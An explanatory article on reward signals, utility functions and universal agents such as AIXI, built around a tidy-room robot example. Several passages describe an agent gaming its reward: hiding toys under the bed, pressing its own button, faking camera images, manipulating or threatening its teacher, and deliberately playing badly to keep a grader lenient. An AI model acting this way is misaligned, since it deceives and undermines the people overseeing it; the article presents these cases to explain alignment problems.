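# Where reward and utility functions come from in universal and Bayesian models of rational agents

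## What are rewards, utilities and universal agents?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a system that chooses its actions to do as well as it can by some measure, given its beliefs. The measure is usually a reward or a utility function. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step and tries to accumulate. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent calculates that number itself. Most of the theory takes the measure as fixed and derives how the agent should revise its beliefs, how far ahead it should plan, and when it should stop exploring and use what it has learned.

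*Universal agents* are idealised systems with unlimited computation that plan for every environment a computer program could generate. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is not computable, so no machine can run it, but it gives an exact definition of acting well in an unknown world. That makes it useful for studying how much of an agent's behaviour follows from general principles and how much depends on a goal from elsewhere.

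### Agents, environments and the value of a policy

Suppose a household wants a robot to keep a room tidy. A supervisor checks the room from time to time and, if she is pleased with it, presses a button that sends the robot a 1. The robot receives a 0 at all other times. The supervisor is the robot's *principal*, the person whose goals it is meant to serve.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a repeating cycle in which the agent sends an *action* and the environment returns a *percept*. The robot's action might be a command to its wheels and gripper. Its percept has two parts: an *observation*, such as a camera image, and the reward, here the 0 or 1 from the button. The environment is everything beyond the robot's inputs and outputs, including the furniture, the toys on the floor, the button and the supervisor.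 Hutter models the agent and environment as two computer programs connected by two tapes, one for each direction. Each program also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. The robot therefore receives only images and numbers, and has no direct access to the supervisor's idea of tidiness.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the remaining definitions in their current form. A *history* is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for every possible history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each percept for every history and action. Both rules can depend on the entire past, so a sock that the robot kicked behind the radiator on Monday can affect what the supervisor does on Friday. The framework doesn't assume that the latest camera image contains everything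 that matters.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs some rule for trading early ones against late ones. The usual device is a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, such that a reward *k* steps in the future counts for γ to the power *k* of its face value. The expected value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history *h* that ends just before step *t*, is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;h\Big].$$

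In this formula, the history is given, π chooses every action from now on, and ν supplies the percepts. Each possible future has a discounted total of rewards *r*. The formula averages these totals, weighted by each future's probability, and the factor in front keeps the result between 0 and 1 when the rewards are in that range. The result is the policy's "value", which is a forecast of reward and is unrelated to human values. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

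Averaging can lead an agent to choose a gamble over a certain gain. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10 and an even chance of $100. The gamble has an expected value of $50, so an agent that counts money as utility takes it. The axioms of rational choice address why a rational agent should rank its options by an average.

The discount factor looks like a technicality, but it shapes what the agent does. With γ at 0.99, all rewards beyond the next 459 steps together carry less than one per cent of the weight. With γ at 0.9, the same is true of everything beyond the next 44. The more patient robot may find it worthwhile to spend an hour sorting a cupboard, and the other will do whatever brings a press of the button soon. Hutter makes the point with chess. If the agent receives a 1 only on winning a game, an agent that looks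 one move ahead plays very badly, and it would still play very badly if the designer refined the reward to take account of the pieces on the board. (Hutter himself mostly uses a fixed lifetime and a plain sum of rewards in place of discounting. That moves the choice to the length of the lifetime.)

### Signals, reward functions and utility functions

Writers on these agents use "reward" for two different things and "utility" for at least two more, and many disagreements about where goals come from depend on which meaning is intended.

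In Hutter's scheme, the reward is a signal that the agent receives from outside as part of its percept. Hutter's reason is that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Suppose a supervisor presses a button to reward a robot for tidying a room. The robot needs no notion of tidiness to receive the reward. Only the supervisor knows the rule that turns events in the room into numbers, and the robot can only guess at it from the pattern of presses.

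*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) places the reward function inside the agent. The environment sends only observations, and the agent computes its reward at each step by applying a fixed function to the history so far, its latest action and the latest observation. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, by contrast, the environment provides a designated reward signal. Computed reward is formally the broader notion, since the observation may include the state of a button and the function may just return that state. In practice, a robot with a computed reward has its rule from the first step, for instance "count the patches of bare carpet in the image". But a designer had to write that rule, and bare carpet in an image is not quite what the household wanted.

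A utility function over histories assigns one number to an entire history instead of a reward to each step. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the discounted sum of rewards in the definition of value with such a function, subject to a continuity condition that guarantees an optimal policy. The discounted sum is then one utility function among many. Another might assign the maximum utility to seven tidy evenings in a row and zero to six. For an agent with a finite lifetime, rewards can express any such utility function if they can depend on the whole history, because the reward can be zero until the last step and then equal the utility of the whole history.

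A utility function over world states instead assigns a number to the actual state of the room, such as where the toys are. Agents in this framework receive only percepts, not the state itself. To use such a function, the robot needs an account of what state the room would be in under each of its hypotheses about the environment. It can then average the utilities of those states, weighted by how probable it considers each hypothesis. Someone also has to decide which features of a hypothesis correspond to the toys and the floor.

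These measures can give different values for the same evening in the tidy room. The robot pushes all the toys under the bed, and the supervisor glances in, sees a clear floor and presses the button. Reward as a signal is 1, the same as if the robot had tidied properly. A utility over histories that scores only the evening's last image is also high. One that also scores the earlier images could be lower, because they show the toys going under the bed and a designer who foresaw the trick could have made the function subtract for it. A utility over world states is low, provided that its designer counted toys under a bed as untidy.

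Suppose the robot drives into the button and presses it. The reward signal becomes 1, because its definition doesn't distinguish between a press by the supervisor and a press by the robot. The score for the camera images doesn't change, though holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens would raise it. Neither action moves the toys, so neither changes the utility over world states. Utility over world states has a different weakness. The robot acts on its beliefs about the room, so if they are mistaken, it will pursue a tidy room that exists only in its model.

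### Beliefs about the environment

So far the environment ν has been given, but a real agent does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent therefore spreads its belief over many candidates. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that a hypothesis, a model and an environment are the same thing for this purpose, since each gives a probability for whatever comes next, given what came before. The agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns every candidate a positive weight, with the weights adding up to one. After each percept, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the percept, then rescales the weights so they again add up to one. The new weights are the *posterior*.

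The robot has two hypotheses about the supervisor, each with a prior weight of 0.5. Either she is attentive and presses the button with probability 0.9 when the robot has cleared the floor, or she presses it at random with probability 0.5. The robot clears the floor three times and gets three presses. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 under the attentive hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 under the random one. Since the prior weights are equal, the posterior weight of the attentive hypothesis is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85.

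The robot can act without first choosing a single candidate. It can predict with the *mixture*, the average of all the candidates' predictions weighted by its current belief in each. Under the mixture, the probability that a press follows tidying was 0.70 before the three presses and is 0.84 after them.

Mixtures predict well if the true environment is among the candidates. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* reports that the expected gap between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all future steps in a suitable measure of distance, never exceeds the natural logarithm of one over the prior weight of the true environment. If that weight is 2 to the minus 100, the bound is about 69. Because the total is finite over infinitely many steps, the expected gap must shrink toward zero. The bound grows as the prior weight of the true environment shrinks, so a poor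 prior allows more total error.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed including as candidates all hypotheses that can be expressed as programs for a general-purpose computer, and favouring the short programs. Each program's prior weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a particular 20-bit program has a weight of about 1 in a million.

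The scheme combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence with Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest complete description, called Kolmogorov complexity and written *K*. A thousand nines in a row have a short description, so they are simpler than a thousand random digits, which have no description shorter than the digits themselves.

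Solomonoff's concern was prediction alone. Hutter extended the idea to environments that respond to actions, and the resulting *universal mixture*, in the form that Wyeth and Hutter use, is

$$\xi=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu,$$

where the sum runs over all environments in a very broad class that includes every computable one. AIXI is the agent whose policy has the highest expected value when ξ stands in for the unknown environment. Since rewards are part of the percept, the mixture covers them too. In the words of *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI assigns prior probabilities to "each computable environment and reward function", with the simpler ones exponentially more likely. The tidy-room robot, built on this plan, would begin with some belief in a supervisor who likes bare floors, some in a supervisor who likes symmetry, and some in a button that is stuck.

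Description length depends on the language used, and a language can be designed to give any one complicated thing a short description. Hutter notes that switching from one universal computer to another changes lengths by no more than a constant. That constant matters less in the long run, but it can have a large effect early on, since a constant of 20 bits changes a starting weight by a factor of about a million. The effect does not always fade, either. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some universal priors are so bad that AIXI never converges to acting optimally, though added exploration can fix this. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

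The other qualification is that a good predictor needs only to watch, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Hutter gives an example with two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent is rewarded forever or never. The action that brings reward in one environment brings none in the other, so whatever the agent does first, it will get no reward in one of them, and nothing it learns later can change that.

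Some parts of such a model can be derived. Once the prior is chosen, Bayes' rule fixes every later belief, and once the rewards and discounting are also set, the best policy can be calculated, at least in principle. Somebody has to choose the range of possible actions and percepts, the universal computer used to measure simplicity, and the discount factor or lifetime. Hutter regards the planning horizon as the only significant arbitrary element in AIXI and describes the theory as otherwise free of parameters. He doesn't list the reward because in his scheme it arrives with the percepts and so belongs to the environment. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) makes the dependence on reward more explicit, starting its derivation from "a definition of reward" that it takes as given. In the tidy-room example, a woman with a button or a programmer with a formula for bare carpet supplies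 the reward. How much of what they supply could the theory derive instead?

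## Do the axioms of rational choice tell an agent what to want?

*Representation theorems* in decision theory start with an agent's preferences and list conditions that make them consistent. If the conditions hold, every outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. This explains why a rational agent would rank its options by an average. The theorems take the preferences as given and don't explain where they came from, so although they seem to, they don't derive a utility function from rationality alone.

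### From preferences to numbers

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. In their setting a person chooses between *lotteries*, each of which assigns known probabilities to a set of outcomes. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a modern statement of the four axioms. In words, they are:

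- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes *p* at least as much as *q*, and *q* at least as much as *r*, then she likes *p* at least as much as *r*.
- *Independence*: if she mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions, her preference between them stays the same.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks *p* above *q* and *q* above *r*, some mixture of *p* and *r* is exactly as good to her as *q*.

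A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as she does.

The supervisor of the tidy-room robot likes the toys best in the cupboard (A), less in a heap in the corner (B), and least all over the floor (C). We assign A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, then offer her a choice between the heap for certain and a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise. She takes the gamble if the chance of A is 0.9 and keeps the heap if it is 0.5. By continuity, there is a break-even point in between. If it is 0.7, the utility of B is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

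The independence axiom extends this to every other lottery. Since she is indifferent between B and a 0.7 chance of A (and C otherwise), she can replace B with that gamble in any lottery. A fair coin toss between B and C then becomes a 0.35 chance of A, so she should prefer a 0.4 chance of A to the coin toss. Every lottery reduces to a single probability of getting A instead of C, and that probability is its expected utility.

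A person can refuse to gamble with money without breaking any axiom. If she prefers a certain $10 to an even chance of $100, her utility for $10 is more than halfway from her utility for nothing to her utility for $100.

The values 1 and 0 for the two ends of the scale were arbitrary. With A at 10 and C at −10, the heap gets 4, and the supervisor makes all the same choices. Her choices also stay the same if every utility is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount, so it makes no sense to say that she likes one outcome twice as much as another, or to compare her 0.7 with somebody else's. B always lies seven tenths of the way from C to A. Her toddler, who likes the toys best all over the floor, can satisfy the axioms equally well. The axioms rule out some combinations of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but they leave the ranking itself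 to the agent.

### Probabilities from choices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the person choosing knows the probabilities, but usually nobody can tell a supervisor the exact chance of rain tonight. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to recover both a person's beliefs and their utilities from their choices.

Ramsey starts with an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as the toss of a coin. One bet gives her A on heads and C on tails, and another gives her C on heads and A on tails. She does care whether she gets A or C, so if she is indifferent between the bets, she must consider heads and tails equally probable. Ramsey can then use these bets to measure her utilities. An outcome that she likes as much as either bet has a utility halfway between those of A and C, and further bets locate the quarter points, the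 eighths and so on. Ramsey can use these utilities to measure her other beliefs. Suppose A has utility 1 and C has utility 0. If she is indifferent between an outcome with utility 0.3 and a bet that gives her A if it rains and C if it doesn't, her probability of rain is 0.3.

The statistician Leonard Savage developed the idea into a full theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory people choose between *acts*, which assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. He reverses Ramsey's order and starts with beliefs. If the supervisor would rather stake a prize on rain than on a late bus, she considers rain more probable. Further axioms turn such comparisons into exact probabilities, and her utilities then follow much as they do for von Neumann and Morgenstern. The probabilities are unique, but the utilities are again fixed only up to scale and zero point. The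 utilities must also be bounded, a condition that matters for universal agents.

Savage can separate belief from desire only by assuming that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Suppose the family stays indoors when it rains, so a clear floor is worth more to the supervisor on a wet night. She may prefer "A if it rains" to "A if it stays dry" even though she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. An observer who relied on Savage's assumption would wrongly conclude that she thinks rain is more likely.

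Savage's axioms constrain beliefs as little as they constrain utilities. One person may start out nearly certain of rain and another nearly certain of a dry night, as long as each is consistent. The universal mixture narrows the choice of prior by favouring short programs, but it has no counterpart for utilities.

### Does utility cause choices or summarise them?

Economists often treat a utility function as just a summary of choices. On that reading, A's higher utility can't explain why the supervisor chooses A over B, since A gets the higher number only because she chooses it. A utility function can also be a mechanism that produces choices. The robot that counts patches of bare carpet has one in its program, which calculates a score for each option and selects the highest-scoring one.

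Representation theorems show only that a consistent chooser acts *as if* she were maximising expected utility, however she makes her choices. A robot that looked up each response in an enormous table containing no numbers could satisfy every axiom.

The difference between the two readings matters when circumstances change. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions a kind of experiment in which a rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence that it has a goal. If it keeps going there, it may only have a habit. Before the move, both kinds of rat make the same choices, so one utility function summarises both.

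Abel and Ho apply a similar distinction to rewards. They argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Its meaning comes from the preferences between policies that result when the agent adds up its rewards, and two quite different sets of rewards can produce the same preferences. Changes to the rewards can also alter behaviour by accident. Suppose a designer gives the tidying robot a small bonus for each toy it puts in the box. Unless the robot loses as much when it takes a toy out, it can keep earning bonuses by putting the same toy in and taking it out again. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it equals the change in some quantity determined by the state, such as the number of toys in the box.

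Someone who builds an agent works in the opposite direction from the theorems, writing the numbers first and deriving the agent's preferences from them. If the designer types 7 where 5 would have matched what the household wanted, the robot's preferences will be somewhat wrong but still consistent, so checking them against the axioms of rational choice won't reveal the mistake.

### The reward hypothesis

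Researchers in reinforcement learning have their own version of the claim that numbers are enough, called the *reward hypothesis*. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

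They make four assumptions about what the hypothesis means:

1. A goal is a preference relation over probability distributions on finite histories. It doesn't mention the environment, which only determines how probable each history is under a given policy.
2. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onward, the histories it produces are always at least as good.
3. Each pair of an observation and an action has a reward and its own discount factor between 0 and 1. One policy earns at least as much as another if its expected discounted total is at least as high from some step onward.
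4. The hypothesis is true if, for every goal, some rewards and discounts rank the policies exactly as the goal does.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are sufficient. They supply a utility for every history, and the reward for each step can be the change in utility at that step. Suppose the utility is 0 at the start, 0.2 after Monday and 0.7 after Tuesday. The rewards are then 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7, the utility of the whole history.

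Such a reward may require perfect memory, so most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference. Let *t* be a single step and let *t*·*A* be the distribution *A* with that step placed in front of every history. The axiom compares two gambles. One gives *t*·*A* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)) and *B* otherwise. The other gives *t*·*B* with that same probability and *A* otherwise. The person must be indifferent between them, whatever *A*, *B* and *t* are. In terms of utilities, this means that

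$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big].$$

An extra step at the start may shrink the difference between two futures by the factor γ(*t*), but it can't create a difference or reverse one. When γ(*t*) is 1, the person doesn't mind which of two equally probable futures the extra step delays.

The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward *r* and a discount function γ such that

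$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every step *t* and history *h*, with the empty history at zero. The main step of the proof is short. Put the empty history in place of *B* in the previous equation, and what remains is this formula, with *r*(*t*) equal to the utility of a history that consists of *t* alone. The rewards are unique except for their scale.

A supervisor who assigns the maximum utility to seven tidy evenings in a row and zero to anything less breaks the fifth axiom. She assigns zero to both six tidy evenings and six evenings with one lapse. If one more tidy evening is added at the start of each, the first sequence is worth the maximum and the second is still worth zero. The difference in utility has gone from zero to a positive number, which multiplying by a discount factor cannot do.

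Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the rewards and discounts from a preference relation already known to satisfy all five axioms. The algorithm uses this relation to sort the empty history, every one-step history, and every history in which the same step occurs twice. For each history, it then searches for the probability that makes a gamble between the best and worst of these histories equally good, as in the example of the heap of toys. If one tidy evening has a utility of 1 and two have a utility of 1.9, the formula gives a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Somebody must be able to make all these comparisons beforehand, including the ones between gambles, and a robot with a camera would require far too many.

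The preferences can be the agent's own or a designer's. In the designer's case, the designer sends the agent its rewards, and the relevant histories consist of what the designer observes. These observations may include the toys under the bed that the robot's camera misses. The theorem works the same way in both cases, and it gives no reason to start from one person's preferences instead of another's.

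### A task that no Markov reward can express

Two years earlier, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. Suppose the robot sweeps the kitchen and then the hall, each either clockwise or anticlockwise. The supervisor wants it to change direction between the rooms, so she accepts only clockwise then anticlockwise, or the reverse.

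If the state is just the room, a Markov reward consists of four numbers, one for each direction in each room. The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to the sum of these four numbers, with the hall's numbers discounted, and so do the totals of the two unacceptable policies. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Any rewards that make both acceptable policies optimal also make the other two optimal.

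How much a reward can express depends partly on how strictly one defines the task. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to go anticlockwise in both rooms. By the same sums, no Markov reward can make the other three policies equal to each other and better than that one. But a reward of 1 for clockwise and 0 for anticlockwise places all three above it, with totals of 2, 1 and 1 against 0 if there is no discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that the problem becomes trivial if a task is a single desired policy with one fixed action for each state. The designer can then give a reward of 1 whenever the agent follows the policy and 0 otherwise, but must already have decided what the agent should do in every state.

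The two-room example is no longer a counterexample when whole histories serve as states. When the robot reaches the hall, its history records which way it went round the kitchen, so the reward in the hall can be 1 for going the opposite way and 0 for going the same way. Abel and colleagues deliberately excluded rewards of this kind, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning such a reward may be unrealistic. Bowling and colleagues trace the counterexample to a violation of the fifth axiom and note that a richer state resolves it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes the same remedy for an agent that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and is still waiting. Adding the missing information to the state makes the reward Markov. AIXI already conditions its actions on the complete history, so the counterexample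 isn't a problem for it.

A related limit remains for choices that never occur in the same history. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot sweeps only the kitchen or only the hall. The supervisor still wants a policy that would go opposite ways in the two rooms. No history contains both choices, so the argument from equal sums applies again, even to rewards that depend on history. Her preference violates independence, because the direction she wants in the hall depends on what the robot would have done in the kitchen.

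In another of the 2021 counterexamples, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, because the two policies produce identical histories.

Tasks that no Markov reward can express turn up even when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting of their experiments, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets of less similar policies were less likely to have one. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable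 reward.

### Goals that break the axioms

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who expresses a goal as a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies the five axioms, and should check whether it does.

Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In the usual dollar version of a choice that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so holding both preferences violates independence. Ordinary caution about money, such as preferring the certain $10, is compatible with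 the axiom.

Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint can violate independence too. Suppose a robot should tidy as well as possible while breaking no more than half a vase per evening on average. A careful sweep scores 5 for tidiness and breaks nothing, while a fast sweep scores 9 but breaks one vase on average, so the robot should choose the careful sweep. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot sweeps or stays in its dock. Planning a fast sweep now scores 4.5 on average and breaks half a vase, which is within the limit, while planning a careful one scores 2.5, so the robot should plan the fast sweep. But if the flip results in a sweep, the limit applies to that sweep alone, and the robot should choose the careful one after all. Bowling and colleagues concede that one might reject independence, but they find it much harder to accept a goal under which the better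 choice in a possible future changes merely because that future has arrived.

Shakerinava and colleagues give up continuity instead. They allow an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs any gain. If running over the cat is such an outcome, no gamble between a perfectly tidy room and running over the cat is exactly as good as an untidy room. Representing these preferences requires an ordered list of numbers rather than a single number. The robot first compares its options by the probability of running over the cat, and considers tidiness only to break ties.

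The objection to completeness is that people may have no preference to represent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* draws this objection from the economist Robert Aumann and the philosopher Ruth Chang. Aumann questioned in 1962 whether it was reasonable to expect a person to rank every pair of options. Chang has written about whether abstract values such as happiness and justice can be compared. Even a walk on the beach and a breakfast have no obvious common measure.

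A defender of the axiom can answer that completeness permits indifference, and that someone who can't choose between the walk and the breakfast is simply indifferent. A well-known test of this answer is to add a slice of toast to the breakfast. She certainly prefers the larger breakfast to the smaller one, so if she had been indifferent between the smaller breakfast and the walk, she should now prefer the larger breakfast to the walk. Often she still has no preference between them, so she wasn't indifferent before.

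Another defence is that she has to do something, and if she goes for the walk, an observer can record that she preferred it. This works if utility only summarises her choices, although she may choose the breakfast tomorrow and contradict the summary. But if a preference is supposed to explain the choice, the defence fails, because she may have picked at random.

A stronger defence is that gaps in her preferences can leave her worse off. She exchanges the larger breakfast for the walk, which she doesn't consider worse, and then exchanges the walk for the smaller breakfast, which she doesn't consider worse than the walk. Each exchange is permissible, but together they leave her with a breakfast she likes less than the one she had. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. That rule requires her to remember her earlier options, but not to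 rank the walk against either breakfast.

Aumann proved that without completeness, but with a suitable form of continuity, some utility function still agrees with every preference a person has. That function also ranks pairs of options that she has not ranked, and different functions may rank those pairs differently. One can instead keep a set of utility functions and attribute a preference to her only where all of them agree, but a designer who needs a single reward has to choose one of them. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its passengers have no settled view of how much risk a saved minute is worth, the taxi will still trade risk against time at a definite rate, which the designer will have chosen.

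## Where does the reward come from in AIXI?

AIXI's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Its definition doesn't specify what the rewards are for, so the source of the reward signal, which is outside the agent, determines whether AIXI ends up tidying rooms or playing chess.

### The AIXI equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. If *t* is the current step and *m* is the last step of the agent's life, the agent's next action is

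$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, and *U* is the universal computer that runs it. Given a sequence of actions, the program outputs a sequence of observations *o* and rewards *r*. The last sum adds 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) for every program that outputs a particular sequence, where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. The total is the sequence's weight, and short programs contribute most of it.

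The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To their left is the planning. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. They alternate because a later action can depend on percepts that arrive before it. (The weights don't add up to one, but rescaling them would change the score of every action by the same factor.)

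Rewards appear in this equation both as the goal and as evidence. The agent maximises future rewards, which are in the brackets. Past rewards appear only in the condition on *q*, where a program must reproduce them to remain in the sum. If the supervisor of the tidy-room robot pressed the button last Monday, the robot now uses that press only to predict later presses.

Suppose a robot is at its last step, and only two programs still fit its history. One is 10 bits long and predicts a press if the robot sweeps and none if it waits. The other is 12 bits long and predicts the reverse. Sweeping scores 1/1,024 and waiting scores 1/4,096, so the robot sweeps. If it had one more step and the sweep brought no press, the first program would drop out of the sum and the robot would wait on the next step.

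### Why the reward comes from outside

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two programs that start out alike. He removes this symmetry by making part of the agent's percept a reward, because humans will eventually be the environment and want to teach the agent what is good, "not the other way round". The environment may also learn from the agent, and could even treat part of the agent's output as a reward, but only the agent has to learn from its rewards to do well.

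This argument is about who should be in charge, and the mathematics doesn't depend on it. The equation works equally well if the reward comes from a thermometer. In his 2012 survey, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain whose reward combines its own "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body, with rewards and punishments from teachers. Someone has to choose how much weight each part gets. For example, if a full battery gives a reward of 1 at each step and a teacher's approval gives an occasional 0.1, the robot has little reason to leave its charger.

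Hutter expects such a robot to need a teacher at first, since it starts with essentially no knowledge of our world and would otherwise run out of battery. He thinks a rather crude teacher would be enough, as long as the rewards tend to favor the right behavior. He also says the robot might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward.

Hutter writes in the introduction to his 2003 paper that, except in special cases, we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance, and he presents AIXI as a solution to both problems. AIXI handles them together by treating what earns reward as one more unknown feature of the environment.

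How much the reward button helps depends on whether the supervisor can recognise a good result. If she knows what she wants, the robot can learn it from her presses. If she can't put her wishes into words but can recognise a tidy room, she can still press the button at the right times. But if she can't tell good results from bad ones, perhaps because she never looks under the bed, her presses will reflect her mistakes, and AIXI has no other standard for correcting them.

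### Learning what brings reward

*From AGI to ASI* divides an environment into its dynamics, which determine how the world changes and what the agent perceives, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of action and state change. AIXI learns about both in the same way, so it learns that a clear floor leads to a press just as it learns that a dropped cup breaks.

The robot might consider two reward rules. Under the floor rule, the supervisor presses the button whenever she sees no toys on the floor. Under the cupboard rule, she presses it only when the toys are in the cupboard. If the floor rule takes 30 bits to describe, the cupboard rule takes 40, and the two programs are otherwise the same, the floor rule starts with 1,024 times the weight. As long as the robot puts the toys in the cupboard, both rules predict a press, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change.

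One evening the robot pushes the toys under the bed. AIXI doesn't need a curiosity bonus to try this. If the shortcut works, it will save time on every later evening, so the plan with the highest expected reward may include testing it. The supervisor glances in from the door and presses the button, which rules out the hypothesis that the robot gets reward only when the toys are in the cupboard.

The robot now has a correct belief about what brings reward, but the supervisor wanted the toys in the cupboard, and the robot may well know this. The program that best predicts her presses could be a detailed model of her, including this wish and her habit of looking only from the door. But the brackets in the equation contain only rewards, so her wish affects the robot's choices only as far as it helps predict the button. The same is true if the robot finds a way to press the button itself. AIXI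 pursues the press, whereas a robot that served her wish would have to treat the press as evidence of something else that it should pursue.

### Who computes the reward in Hutter's examples?

Hutter supports his claim that AIXI is universal by expressing several familiar kinds of problem in its terms. For each, he defines an environment whose rewards follow from the task, so the task's goal becomes part of the environment. The source of these rewards varies a good deal.

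In chess, the agent's action is a move and its observation is the opponent's reply. The reward is 0 until the game ends, then 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The environment is both opponent and referee, and the referee computes the reward from public rules. If the agent knows the environment and the opponent plays perfectly, maximising expected reward makes the agent play perfectly too.

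AIXI doesn't know the rules at the start, and it would learn little from a single game because the only informative reward arrives at the end, so Hutter imagines a long series of games. At first the agent makes many illegal moves, which lose immediately, so it soon learns which moves are legal. Next it learns which positions are lost and which positions lead to them, and it tries to delay defeat "without having ever experienced or even knowing what it means to win". Eventually it wins by luck, or guesses that checkmate might bring a reward if it happened to the opponent. It then knows the whole game, and Hutter expects it to beat every grandmaster.

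This argument is informal, as he says. It has some experimental support on a much smaller scale. According to Hutter's 2012 survey, a computable approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

If one result per game is too little feedback, Hutter suggests grading individual moves. The grader should raise the standard as the agent improves, so that about half the moves count as good, because a grade carries the most information when good and bad grades are equally likely. This speeds up learning, but the agent now maximises the number of moves the grader considers good instead of its results in the game. An agent that plans far ahead might play badly on purpose to keep the standard low.

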